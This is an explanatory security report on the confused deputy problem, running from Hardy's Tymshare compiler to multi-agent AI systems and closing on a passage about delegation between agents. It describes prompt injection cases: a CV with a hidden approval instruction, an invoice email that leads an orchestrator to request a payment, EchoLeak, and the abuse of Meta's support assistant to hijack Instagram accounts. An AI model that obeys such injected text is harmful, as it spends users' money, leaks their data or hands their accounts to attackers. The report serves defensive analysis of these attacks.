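# Why the confused deputy problem is harder for multi-agent AI systems than for traditional software

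## What is the confused deputy problem, and how does traditional software deal with it?

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority at the request of someone who lacks that authority. Nobody has stolen the program's password or altered its code, and it does only what it has permission to do. The harm occurs because the action runs under the program's authority instead of the requester's. Security researchers have treated this as a distinct kind of vulnerability since the late 1980s, and it occurs in operating systems, web browsers and cloud services. More recently, security engineers have applied the idea to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and often receive tasks from other agents.

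In this report, a principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts when someone judges an action. A deputy is a program or agent that acts for others with authority that those others may not have. Deputies are common in software. A payment service or a database, for example, is useful because it does things for its users that they could not do directly. The difficulty is to let a deputy use its extra authority only for the purposes its owner intended.

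### The compiler at Tymshare

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He describes the story as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users started it with the command RUN (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It wrote these to a file named (SYSX)STAT, a name the engineers built into the compiler. The compiler needed its own permission to write there, so they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its home directory, in this case SYSX.

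The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system looked up the compiler's permissions, found the licence, and opened the file. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

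The operating system applied an own-authority check, which tests only whether the deputy may perform the action. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the check passed whether or not the user had permission too.

Hardy found problems with all the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons for sending output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before the name SYSX existed, and someone with access to SYSX might legitimately want output there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to edit the compiler for each new one.

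The output code was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, it became wrong when somebody granted the compiler its licence, a change made elsewhere for an unrelated reason. To foresee the damage, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right correction would not have been clear. Meanwhile, the system's general rules for opening files kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new clause that allowed some category of access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

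Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources. The user lent it his own permissions by running it, and the licence gave it others. The programmers meant the compiler to use the licence for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but the system gave them no way to specify this. The compiler "serves two masters", he wrote, and it could not keep their authority apart.

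Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler opened the debugging file under the user's authority, a request for (SYSX)BILL failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, permissions covered more than files, and there was no obvious general scheme. The changes also spread throughout the system.

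### A general definition

A definition that covers cases beyond compilers and files appears in a recent paper on how authority passes between services, Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*. It treats a privilege as a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r a resource: writing, say, and the file (SYSX)BILL. Every principal has a set of such pairs. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

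1. U does not have (o, r);
2. D has (o, r);
3. U sends D a request;
4. D carries out (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

In Hardy's story, U is the Tymshare user, D is the compiler, and (o, r) is the right to write to (SYSX)BILL. The definition requires only a mismatch between who caused the action and whose authority permitted it, not malice or a fault in the code.

Read literally, the definition is too broad. Every ordinary run of the compiler met all four conditions, because a user with no right to write to (SYSX)STAT sent a request that caused the compiler to write there. Yet nothing had gone wrong, since the compiler had its licence for exactly this purpose. Gallo's model can exclude these runs because it lets a principal's privileges include operations that the principal is entitled to cause, as well as those it performs directly. A Tymshare user was entitled to cause an entry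 in the statistics file, but not to have his debugging output written over it, and Hardy notes that (SYSX)STAT needed protection too. Both are writes to the same file by the same program, so a pair of operation and resource distinguishes them only if the operation is described in enough detail to include the purpose of the write.

*Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 technical report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, emphasizes that the compiler was entitled to all the access it used, but used it for the wrong purpose. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, emphasizes instead that a component passes on a request without sufficiently preserving where it came from, and so appears to be the source. The two accounts fit together because a system that has lost track of who made a request has little chance of establishing whether the authority it is about to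 use suits that request.

### Access-control lists, ambient authority and capabilities

People usually picture permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. The matrix for the Tymshare case would look like this.

| | User's own file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | write | none | none |
| Compiler | write, while it runs for this user | write | write |

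An access-control list stores the table by column. Each file has a list of the subjects that may use it and how, and the system checks the list when a request arrives. A capability system stores the table by row, so each subject holds a set of tokens for the things it may use. Miller and colleagues argue that the two arrangements are not equivalent, because the table leaves out how a program refers to a resource. Many people in the field had thought they were equivalent, since both record the same cells.

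Under access-control lists, a program refers to a file by a name such as (SYSX)BILL. The name carries no permission, so anyone who knows it can pass it to a program without passing on any right to the file. The permission is kept in a list attached to the file, and the system combines the two only when the deputy makes its request. In the compiler's case, the user supplied the name and Tymshare's engineers granted the permission. Miller and colleagues expect confused deputies wherever names and permissions are conveyed separately like this, and Tyler Close later developed this line of thought into a case against access-control lists in general.

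The permission the compiler used was also ambient authority, which is permission that a program exercises because of what it is, without presenting a grant for the particular request. The standard Unix function for opening a file works this way. The caller supplies a file name and a mode but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails according to the identity under which the program runs. Miller and colleagues compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for people they recognise. Someone running two errands there, one for himself and one for a visitor, cannot open a door only as the visitor's guide, because the doors respond to his own identity on both errands.

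A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and authorises its use. Hardy's paper, subtitled "or why capabilities might have been invented", uses the compiler to argue for them. In a capability system, the engineers who install the compiler give it a capability for the statistics file alone, with no general authority over SYSX. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the destination file instead of a name, and he can pass on only a capability that he holds. He holds none for (SYSX)BILL and can't forge one, so knowing the file's name doesn't help him. The compiler writes its statistics using the engineers' capability and its debugging output using the user's. It therefore can't overwrite the billing file, and the user can't direct debugging output to (SYSX)STAT. This protection requires neither a list of forbidden names nor a rule with fourteen operators.

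Hardy reports that he and his colleagues had feared capability systems would fill their storage with capabilities, but the new systems were usually smaller than the old ones because capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms. In some systems that added capabilities on top of older permissions, however, he found that the combined drawbacks outweighed the combined benefits. Mainstream operating systems nonetheless kept access-control lists and ambient authority, though they also include some capability-like mechanisms. Unix file descriptors, for example, are handles to files already open. When a user redirects a program's output from the command line, the shell opens the file with the user's permissions and the program receives only the open handle. Miller and colleagues give file descriptors and full capability systems the same top rating for protection against confused deputies.

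They acknowledge that capabilities have limits. A deputy that must choose which capability to use for each action is safer than one whose permissions apply automatically, but it can still be confused if it tries every capability it holds until one works. It has to keep track of the purpose for which it received each one. They also note that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

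*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) shows formally that capabilities do not guarantee that a program is free of confused deputy attacks. The paper compares capabilities with access control in a small programming language. With access control, the system checks permission each time a piece of code writes to memory. With capabilities, it prevents code from ever obtaining a reference that the code may not use. Both guarantee that no code writes where the policy forbids it to, and the paper proves that capabilities are the stricter of the two. It also gives what Rajani, Garg and Rezk believe is the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks, and capabilities alone do not ensure that a program meets it.

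Capabilities block explicit designation, where the attacker hands the deputy a reference to something the attacker has no right to use, but they do not block implicit designation. For example, a deputy might legitimately hold capabilities for two files and choose between them according to a number supplied by the caller. The caller can then steer the deputy's authority towards either file without passing a reference to it. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs under which capabilities do stop every such attack, but concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They then turned to provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from. A system that tracks how the caller's data influences the deputy's writes, including by affecting which branch of the code runs, can rule out the attacks with fewer restrictions. This result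 matters for any deputy whose choices depend heavily on what it reads.

### Two remedies in daily use

Because most software still runs on ambient authority, engineers have had to protect deputies case by case. On the web, the deputy is the browser. When a customer signs in to a bank's site, the site stores a cookie in the browser, which attaches it to later requests to the bank. A hostile page open in the same browser can submit a transfer form to the bank's address. The browser attaches the cookie, and the server accepts it as proof that the request came from the customer and transfers the money. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a 2025 analysis written to prepare for a change to the Go programming language's web library, describes this as a confused deputy attack on the cookie's ambient authority.

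MDN's guide for web developers, *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, describes the usual defence, an anti-forgery token. When the bank's server sends out its transfer page, it puts the token, an unpredictable value, in a hidden field of the form. A genuine submission returns the token, and the server refuses any request without it. The hostile page can make the browser send the cookie, but it cannot guess the token. However, developers have to add the token to every form that changes anything, and any form they miss remains vulnerable. For that reason, *Cross-Site Request Forgery* favours a newer method, in which the browser attaches a header showing whether a request began on the same site or on another one. All major browsers have sent this header since 2023. Browser makers also tried to stop sending cookies across sites by default, but mostly failed because too many sign-in systems depended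 on the old behaviour.

Cloud computing has the same problem between companies, and AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives an example. A customer of Amazon's cloud service hires a firm, Example Corp, to monitor its spending. The customer creates a role, a bundle of permissions in its own account that Example Corp may take on, and tells Example Corp the role's identifier. Role identifiers are not secret. A second customer of Example Corp learns or guesses this one, presents it as its own, and asks for the same service. Example Corp is allowed to take on the role, so the request succeeds and the second customer gains access to the first customer's resources. The remedy is an external ID, a unique value that Example Corp assigns to each customer, such as 12345 for the first and 67890 for the second. The first customer then sets its role to require 12345 from whoever takes it on. Example Corp's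 software always sends the value of the customer it is serving, so if the second customer tries again, the software sends 67890 and AWS refuses the request.

According to AWS, anyone with permission to view the role can see its external ID, so the protection depends little on secrecy. It works because Example Corp, not its customers, assigns the values, and its software attaches the right one every time. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains that AWS does not require an external ID on every request to take on a role. The ID is probably necessary where one party can take on roles from several outsiders, but probably unnecessary where all the roles come from a trusted configuration file. The decision is therefore left to the firms that act as deputies. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* reports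 that the security company Praetorian examined 90 vendors and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly.

A related problem can arise between AWS's own services. A customer may let CloudTrail, the logging service, write to one of its storage areas. If the permission names only CloudTrail, a stranger who knows the storage area's name can configure CloudTrail in their own account to send logs there, because the permission doesn't depend on who configured the service. To prevent this, AWS has its services identify the account they are acting for, so the storage owner can restrict access by account.

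### What the remedies rely on

Each of these measures supplies information that is missing when a program checks only its own authority. The capability conveys the user's right to access the file, the anti-forgery token ties the request to the page where it began, and the external ID identifies the customer being served. Adding this information is fairly easy in traditional software.

Traditional software accepts a fixed set of requests with typed arguments. The compiler accepted a command and an optional file name. A bank's transfer form has fields for the recipient and the amount, and the call to assume an AWS role has separate parameters for the role and the external ID. An engineer can therefore identify the exact field where a caller specifies a resource and require evidence of authority alongside it. The server can recognize a request to transfer money without having to interpret it.

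People can also read the deputy's code and test it. The external ID works only if Example Corp's software attaches the right customer's ID on every code path, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the relevant functions. AWS advises vendors to test each new customer's role with and without the correct ID, and not to store a role that works without it. The test is informative because the same call under the same policy will give the same result later. Miller and colleagues' guarantee for capabilities holds as long as the compiler uses each key for its intended purpose, which a reviewer can also check by reading the compiler's source code.

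Finally, a developer wrote the code at each point where a request from someone with little authority becomes an action taken with greater authority. At Tymshare, that was the line that opened the output file. On a website, it is the code that handles a form. There may be hundreds of these points, but someone can list them all. MDN tells developers to understand every place where their site makes requests that change something, which makes sense only because those places can be listed.

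Real software often fails to enforce the boundary between a request and its typed arguments. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reviews a family of attacks that exploit this failure. In SQL injection, a web application builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, and the database executes part of the input as a command. Cross-site scripting does something similar in web pages, and buffer overflows do so in a program's memory. SQL injection has existed for nearly thirty years. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards better defaults.

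Inspection fails in practice too. Hardy's engineers could have read every line of the compiler, but they still missed the problem the licence created, because it changed the effect of code that nobody had edited. Praetorian's figure shows that specialised vendors made mistakes in a remedy the cloud provider had documented for them. Traditional systems are therefore disorderly too, but they differ from AI agents in that someone found a repair for each of these failures that restores the missing condition. Parameterised queries, for instance, send the structure of a database command separately from the visitor's values, so the database engine cannot treat any value as part of the command.

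### AI agents, handoffs and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. Developers write each tool as an ordinary function, such as one that searches the web, queries a database or sends an email. The model reads its input text and produces a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the task is done. The tool call usually has a name from a fixed list and typed arguments, much like the calls described above, but anything in the text the model has read may lead to it, including text with no such structure.

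Developers often combine several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research feature for the company's Claude models. A lead agent, called an orchestrator, analyses the user's question, divides it into parts and creates other agents, called sub-agents, that search in parallel and report back. The orchestrator uses ordinary language to give each sub-agent an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Anthropic found that short descriptions often failed. When sub-agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

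A handoff here means a message by which one agent gives work or results to another. OpenAI's documentation uses the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff transfers control of the conversation to a specialist agent, which then answers the user itself. If a manager agent consults a specialist but keeps control of the answer, the specialist counts as a tool. The distinction affects which agent is responsible for the reply, but text passes from one model to another in both cases. The software also presents both options to the model in much the same way, since OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a handoff to a refund agent appears as another tool the model can call.

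Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does so. This meets all four conditions given earlier: the applicant has no authority to approve anyone, the screening system does, the CV serves as the request, and the approval follows from it. The applicant needed no access to the system beyond being able to submit a document.

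David C argues against expecting a fix for prompt injection that works like parameterised queries. A database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, so engineers can keep them separate. A language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text, with no built-in distinction between them. Developers can mark some passages as data or train a model to give priority to others. Both methods reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither enforces the separation. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose mistakes the rest of the system has to contain. This is an engineer's judgement about current language models, and he offers no proof of it.

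In a multi-agent system, hostile text can reach a powerful agent indirectly. A sub-agent may read a web page and report its findings to an orchestrator that can send email or change records. If the page contained an instruction, some form of it can end up in the report alongside the requested findings. The orchestrator is then in the same position as the compiler, with its own authority and a request from someone else. The difference is that this request is a paragraph of prose from an agent whose reports the orchestrator normally acts on.

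## Why is it not enough to check whether the deputy may act?

The easiest thing to verify about a request is whether the program that received it has permission to carry it out. Most access control works this way. A component called a reference monitor receives the identity of a principal, an operation and a resource, and returns yes or no. When the principal is the deputy, this is the own-authority check that let Tymshare's compiler overwrite the billing file. Any system that relies on this check alone has the same weakness, which follows from the definition of a confused deputy:

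1. The result of an own-authority check depends only on the deputy D, the operation o and the resource r. The check passes if D holds the privilege (o, r) and fails if it does not.
2. In every confused deputy case, D holds (o, r). This is one of the conditions in Gallo's definition. Without the privilege, D could not have done the harm.
3. The check therefore passes in every confused deputy case.
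4. D also needs (o, r) to carry out the same action for someone entitled to it, so the check passes in those cases too.

Checking whether the deputy may act gives the same result for proper and improper requests, because the check's inputs are the same in both cases. Running the check more often or requiring stronger proof of the deputy's identity doesn't help tell them apart.

Describing operations more finely does not make an own-authority check sufficient. Suppose "pay $4,800" became "pay $4,800 for someone entitled to request it", so that D held the privilege only in the proper cases. To apply that rule, the system would have to find out who was behind the request, and an own-authority check does not use that information.

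Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that when an agent calls a tool to carry out a task a user has delegated, it matters more whether the right principal authorised that particular action for that task than whether the agent holds a credential. An agent can prove its identity and present a valid token but still lack the authority to take that action for that user.

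### Close's argument about three parties

Tyler Close argued more generally in *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, that access-control lists cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the system loses necessary information each time one principal sends a message to another. With two principals, the one who sends the request is also the one who wants the action, so checking the sender's permissions is enough. With three, a message from the first can cause the second to send a request to the third. The third receives only the second's identity, so it checks only the second's permissions.

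Close (2009) gave a worked example in a message to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage service. The storage service decides whether to allow a request by looking at which site sent it. To print a photo, the sites do the following:

1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
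2. The printing site creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address.
3. The photo site asks the storage service to copy the photo to that address.

A hostile printing site can reply in step 2 with the address of another of the user's photos. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy the first photo over the second. The photo site has permission to write to its own photos, so the request succeeds and the user loses the second photo. The printing site never had permission to change that photo, and it did not need to contact the storage service.

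Ian Hickson, then the editor of the HTML standard, answered that the photo site had trusted hostile input. Close asked what validation it should have done. Like the address in an honest reply, this one was in the right form and pointed to a place where the photo site was allowed to write. The photo site could compare each address with a list of its own photos, but Hardy had already rejected a similar list of forbidden names for the compiler. Close proposed making each address a capability.

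His argument applies to systems that decide by the sender's identity alone. It does not show that every system with access-control lists must fail, since AWS keeps the lists but uses external IDs to restore some of the missing information. The argument still applies to most multi-agent systems in their simplest form, because a user, an orchestrator and a sub-agent make three principals, and anyone who wrote what the agents read is another.

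### Three stronger checks

A better check has to use something besides the deputy's own permissions. It could use the permissions of the request's sender, the permissions of the user who started the task, or the user's mandate, meaning what the user asked for. In the table, P(X) is the set of privileges that X holds, D is the deputy, S is the immediate sender, U is the user, and M is the set of actions within the mandate. As in Gallo's model, a privilege may be a right to cause an action through someone else.

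| Check | What it tests | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Own-authority check | The deputy may perform the action | (o, r) ∈ P(D) |
| Sender check | The deputy and the immediate sender both may | (o, r) ∈ P(D) ∩ P(S) |
| User-authority check | The deputy and the originating user both may | (o, r) ∈ P(D) ∩ P(U) |
| Mandate check | The deputy may, and the action is part of what the user asked for | (o, r) ∈ P(D) ∩ M |

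Checking the sender's permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but applying that check to every write would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. As access-control specialist Alan Karp notes in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a discussion Mark Miller began on a capabilities mailing list, the compiler updates its log on its own behalf. An engineer therefore has to decide which actions the deputy takes for others and which it takes for itself. The check also covers only the most recent sender in a chain. If that sender is another deputy with broad permissions, the check tests those permissions, not the permissions of whoever prompted that deputy.

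The user-authority check limits an agent to the authority of the person who started the task. An agent that can normally spend $50,000 can spend only $5,000 when it works for a user with a $5,000 limit. Java and Microsoft's .NET have long used a related method. They inspect the stack, the list of functions that are still running or waiting for others to finish, to verify that all the code responsible for a sensitive action has enough authority. *Beyond stack inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes a known flaw in this method: code that has finished is no longer on the stack, but it may have influenced what happens next. Another method, which takes account of everything that has run, is safe but can block code that has the necessary authority. An agent that reads a document and then acts creates a similar problem, because the document's author is not in the chain of delegation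 but may have determined the action.

Checking the user's authority also requires the user's identity to reach the agent that finally acts. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* reports that the common protocols for connecting agents do not yet offer a mature, shared way to handle delegated authority. Somebody also has to know what the user may do. Karp points out that telling a deputy about a requester's permissions can violate an organisation's policy or even the law, citing HIPAA, the American law on health information.

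Unlike the other checks, the mandate check depends on more than permissions. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, divide it into two parts. Task alignment means that the agent pursues an objective the user authorised, and action alignment means that each action serves that objective. They illustrate the need for both with an instruction to delete a particular file, which could be part of a cleanup the user wanted or an attempt to destroy data. A filter that checks only the wording must either block the cleanup or allow the destruction. Siu and colleagues therefore hold that an action's security can be judged only in relation to its context.

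### An example with invoices

Suppose a company has an orchestrator that reads email and gives work to other agents, including a finance agent that makes payments. A user in the accounts department may pay invoices of up to $5,000. The orchestrator may request payments of up to $50,000 because it also works for managers with higher limits, and the finance agent may make payments up to the same amount.

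| | Read the invoice inbox | Make or request a payment |
|---|---|---|
| User | yes | up to $5,000 |
| Orchestrator | yes | up to $50,000 |
| Finance agent | no | up to $50,000 |
| Outsider who sends an email | no | none |

The user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in the inbox. One email, from an outsider, contains a request to pay $4,800 into an account. The orchestrator mistakes this request for part of its task and asks the finance agent to make the payment. The system now has to check three actions, which are reading the inbox, asking the finance agent to pay, and making the payment. The immediate sender is the user for the first two, because the user gave the orchestrator its task, and the orchestrator for the third.

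| Action | Own authority | Sender | User authority | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator reads the invoices | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Orchestrator requests a $4,800 payment | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Finance agent pays $4,800 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

Only the mandate check stops the payment, because the user asked for a summary. The finance agent may pay this amount, the orchestrator may request it, and the user could have ordered it herself. If she had told the orchestrator to pay a genuine invoice for $4,800, the finance agent could have received a request in the same form, and all the checks would have passed.

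The sender check passes even though the request came from an outsider with no permissions, because the system does not record him as a sender. The orchestrator fetched his email with a tool, so the text arrived as the result of the orchestrator's own action. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping both a delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which shows where each piece of content came from and where it can go. In the invoice example, the delegation graph contains nothing unusual, since the user gave work to the orchestrator, which gave work to the finance agent, but the provenance graph would show that the payment began with an email from outside.

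A system with such a record could stop the payment by refusing every instruction from an outside document, but then the orchestrator couldn't help a user who says "do what our accountant asks in her email". Siu and colleagues argue that instructions in a document can be legitimate when they come from an authorised source and fit the task. They therefore define indirect prompt injection as an instruction in material an agent reads that comes from an unauthorised source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. The $4,800 payment meets both conditions.

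Changing the amount shows what the user-authority check can do. These are the results when the finance agent is about to pay:

| Amount in the email | Own authority | Sender | User authority | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| $12,000 | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| $60,000 | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |

The user-authority check stops a $12,000 payment that the finance agent's and the orchestrator's permissions would both allow. A sender check by the orchestrator would also stop it, because the orchestrator's immediate sender is the user. If every agent applied the sender check correctly, the user's limit would apply to the whole chain. However, the finance agent cannot rely on this when another team or company runs the orchestrator.

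The user-authority check thus reduces the largest possible payment from $50,000 to $5,000. But an attacker who knows or guesses the limit can make repeated requests below it. Ten payments of $4,800 come to $48,000, and each passes unless the user's limit also covers the total. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on such accumulated actions as one of the main gaps in existing defences.

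However, a mandate check cannot replace the user-authority check. Suppose the user tells the orchestrator to pay a $12,000 invoice that she has no authority to pay. The payment passes the mandate check because she asked for it, and only the user-authority check stops it. A safe system needs both checks, so an action must lie in P(D) ∩ P(U) ∩ M.

The set M is easy to work out in this example because summarising invoices doesn't require a payment. If the user had asked the orchestrator to "deal with" the invoices, it would be much less clear whether M included paying them. Siu and colleagues concede that their framework defines what information a system would need but doesn't show how to get it. In particular, the system would have to identify which of the agent's inputs led to an action. No component of the agent reports this, so someone has to infer it from the workings of a neural network.

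### The narrow and wide uses of the term

People disagree about whether the $4,800 payment counts as a confused deputy case. The user has permission to make it, so on one reading nobody gained any authority.

In this narrow sense, a confused deputy does something for its user that the user is not allowed to do. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an undated draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, uses the term this way when it retells Hardy's story with a user who may read a log file but not change it. By this definition, the $12,000 payment is a confused deputy case because it exceeds the user's limit, but the $4,800 payment is not.

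In its wide use, the term also covers cases where a third party uses content to exploit the user's own permissions. Aggarwal uses it this way in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). He describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The assistant has the same access as the signed-in user. When it reads an email from outside, the email leads it to disclose to outsiders information that the user was entitled to see but the sender was not.

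The wide use of the term is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on web security, applies it to clickjacking. In this attack, a hostile page shows the user a game and places an invisible page from another site on top of it. When the user clicks the game, the click lands on a hidden button that might delete her email or turn on her webcam. She is allowed to press that button, and the browser sends her cookies as it would if she had meant to press it. The essay puts clickjacking in the same category as cross-site request forgery, where the bank's customer also has permission to make the transfer.

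Some writers use both senses. Surapani and colleagues first define the confused deputy as an intermediary with authority that the original requester may lack, and later describe prompt injection as a variant in which untrusted content takes effect with a human's authority. Karp prefers a short definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This covers both senses, but it describes an arrangement that makes the attack possible rather than the attack itself, so it also covers every harmless case in which a deputy opens a file that a user has named.

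The wide use of "confused deputy" suits agents better, so the term has that meaning from here on. Gallo's definition still fits if the requester U is the party whose words caused the action. For the $4,800 payment, U is the outsider who wrote the email. He has no right to spend the company's money, but the finance agent does, and the payment happens because of what he wrote. However, the wide use groups together cases that need different remedies. A user-authority check can stop the deputy from exceeding the user's permissions, but it cannot stop an outsider from using those permissions through the deputy.

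### The Instagram account takeovers

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support assistant, which Meta had introduced in March. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the assistant would add an email address to an existing account as part of the normal password reset process. Attackers asked it to add their own addresses to other people's accounts, and could then reset the passwords. Meta told the state of Maine that attackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts, and blamed a bug (Roth, 2026, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*). The attacks ran from 17 April to 31 May, when Meta discovered them and disabled the tool, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password*.

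The accounts included the Obama White House's dormant profile and that of the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had already fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* adds that more users reported losing their accounts the following day, and that members of the channels where the method had spread claimed it still worked.

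This was a confused deputy in the narrow sense, and it involved only one agent. The assistant had permission to change the email address on an account, and the attacker did not. An own-authority check would have passed. A mandate check would also have passed, because the person using the assistant had asked for the change. The system needed a user-authority check to establish whether that person owned the account.

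Meta seems to have had a weak check of this kind. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that Meta appeared to judge ownership by the location of the connection, which a requester can fake. In some cases Meta also asked for a selfie, but attackers used AI to get past this. A user-authority check needs reliable evidence of who the user is, or it may compare the request with the wrong person's permissions.

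Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) calls the failure "an ordinary engineering gap", not a property of AI. That judgement is convincing for this case, because changing an email address is a well-defined action on a named account, and ordinary code could have required proof of ownership first, however the attacker phrased the request. Stack Overflow also recommends that every action carry a record of the principal, the session and the prompt that led to it. Such a record might have revealed much sooner that the assistant was repeating one powerful action for unrelated accounts. The invoice case is harder because the user is who the system takes her to be and the payment is within her limit, so better identification would not help.

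### The argument for least privilege

A common reply is that these checks would matter little if agents had fewer permissions. The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, holds that each user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. If the company cut the finance agent's limit from $50,000 to $5,000, a deceived agent could lose at most $5,000 in a single payment.

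However, the $4,800 payment would still go through. Lowering the limit below $4,800 would block it, but would also stop the finance agent from paying genuine invoices of that size. The deputy must have permission for any action it performs for anyone, and narrowing its permissions does not show which of the requests it can still carry out are proper.

Karp goes further and says that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. Matt Rice, in the same discussion, suggests that a system with a confused deputy may contain no more authority than one without, but that it has unintended connections that let one party reach authority through another. Miller and colleagues had likewise found that preventing confused deputies and achieving least privilege have different requirements. To prevent confused deputies, a system must avoid ambient authority and should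 ideally also stop anyone from naming a resource they have no authority to use. To achieve least privilege, it must be able to create new subjects and resources as it runs, so that it can divide permissions finely enough.

Karp's position is too strong if engineers can set permissions separately for each task. Bucci and colleagues, whose draft Karp edited, advise against giving an agent permission to spend money if its task is only to check a bank balance. Likewise, the company could let the orchestrator read invoices but not request payments while it prepares a summary, so the $4,800 payment would fail. This works because someone has translated the user's request into permissions before the agent starts, which amounts to checking the mandate in advance.

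That translation is difficult for agents. Bucci and colleagues explain that conventional software specifies in detail how to do a task, so an engineer can work out beforehand which permissions it will need. An agent built on a language model decides how to proceed as it works, so the smallest set of permissions it needs changes along the way. In their example, an agent that pays bills the day before they are due needs permission to move the user's money, but that permission could also let it put the money into a risky investment. An engineer could restrict payments to known companies, but the agent would then need further permission whenever a bill came from a new one.

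The agent could start with very few permissions and ask the user for each new one. Bucci and colleagues expect this to work when requests are rare. When requests are frequent, the user starts approving them without much thought, and eventually grants broad permissions to avoid interruptions.

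## What changes when agents routinely give each other work?

In a multi-agent system, an agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it for help, instead of asking the user for the permission. Developers usually intend this. They may give a search agent no access to payments and a finance agent no access to the web, and expect the two to ask each other for help. Such a system therefore meets Gallo's four conditions, read literally, in normal operation.

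*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, notes that one agent can make a confused deputy of another only where agents are allowed to delegate tasks to each other. This condition excludes few multi-agent systems, since delegation is the main reason for using several agents.

### Why the direction of a request is a poor warning sign

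At Tymshare, too, users routinely sent requests to a compiler with more privileges than they had, but they could direct it to the wrong resource only through the file name. A finance agent accepts requests for anything its tools can do. An orchestrator may ask it to check a balance, correct a supplier's address or pay an invoice, and each request arrives as a message from the same sender.

Suppose a finance agent receives 1,000 requests a day from less privileged agents, and one of them is improper. An alarm that went off for every such request would be wrong 999 times. A far better detector might catch 99% of improper requests and wrongly flag only 1% of proper ones. It would still flag about ten proper requests for every improper one, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when proper requests greatly outnumber improper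 ones.

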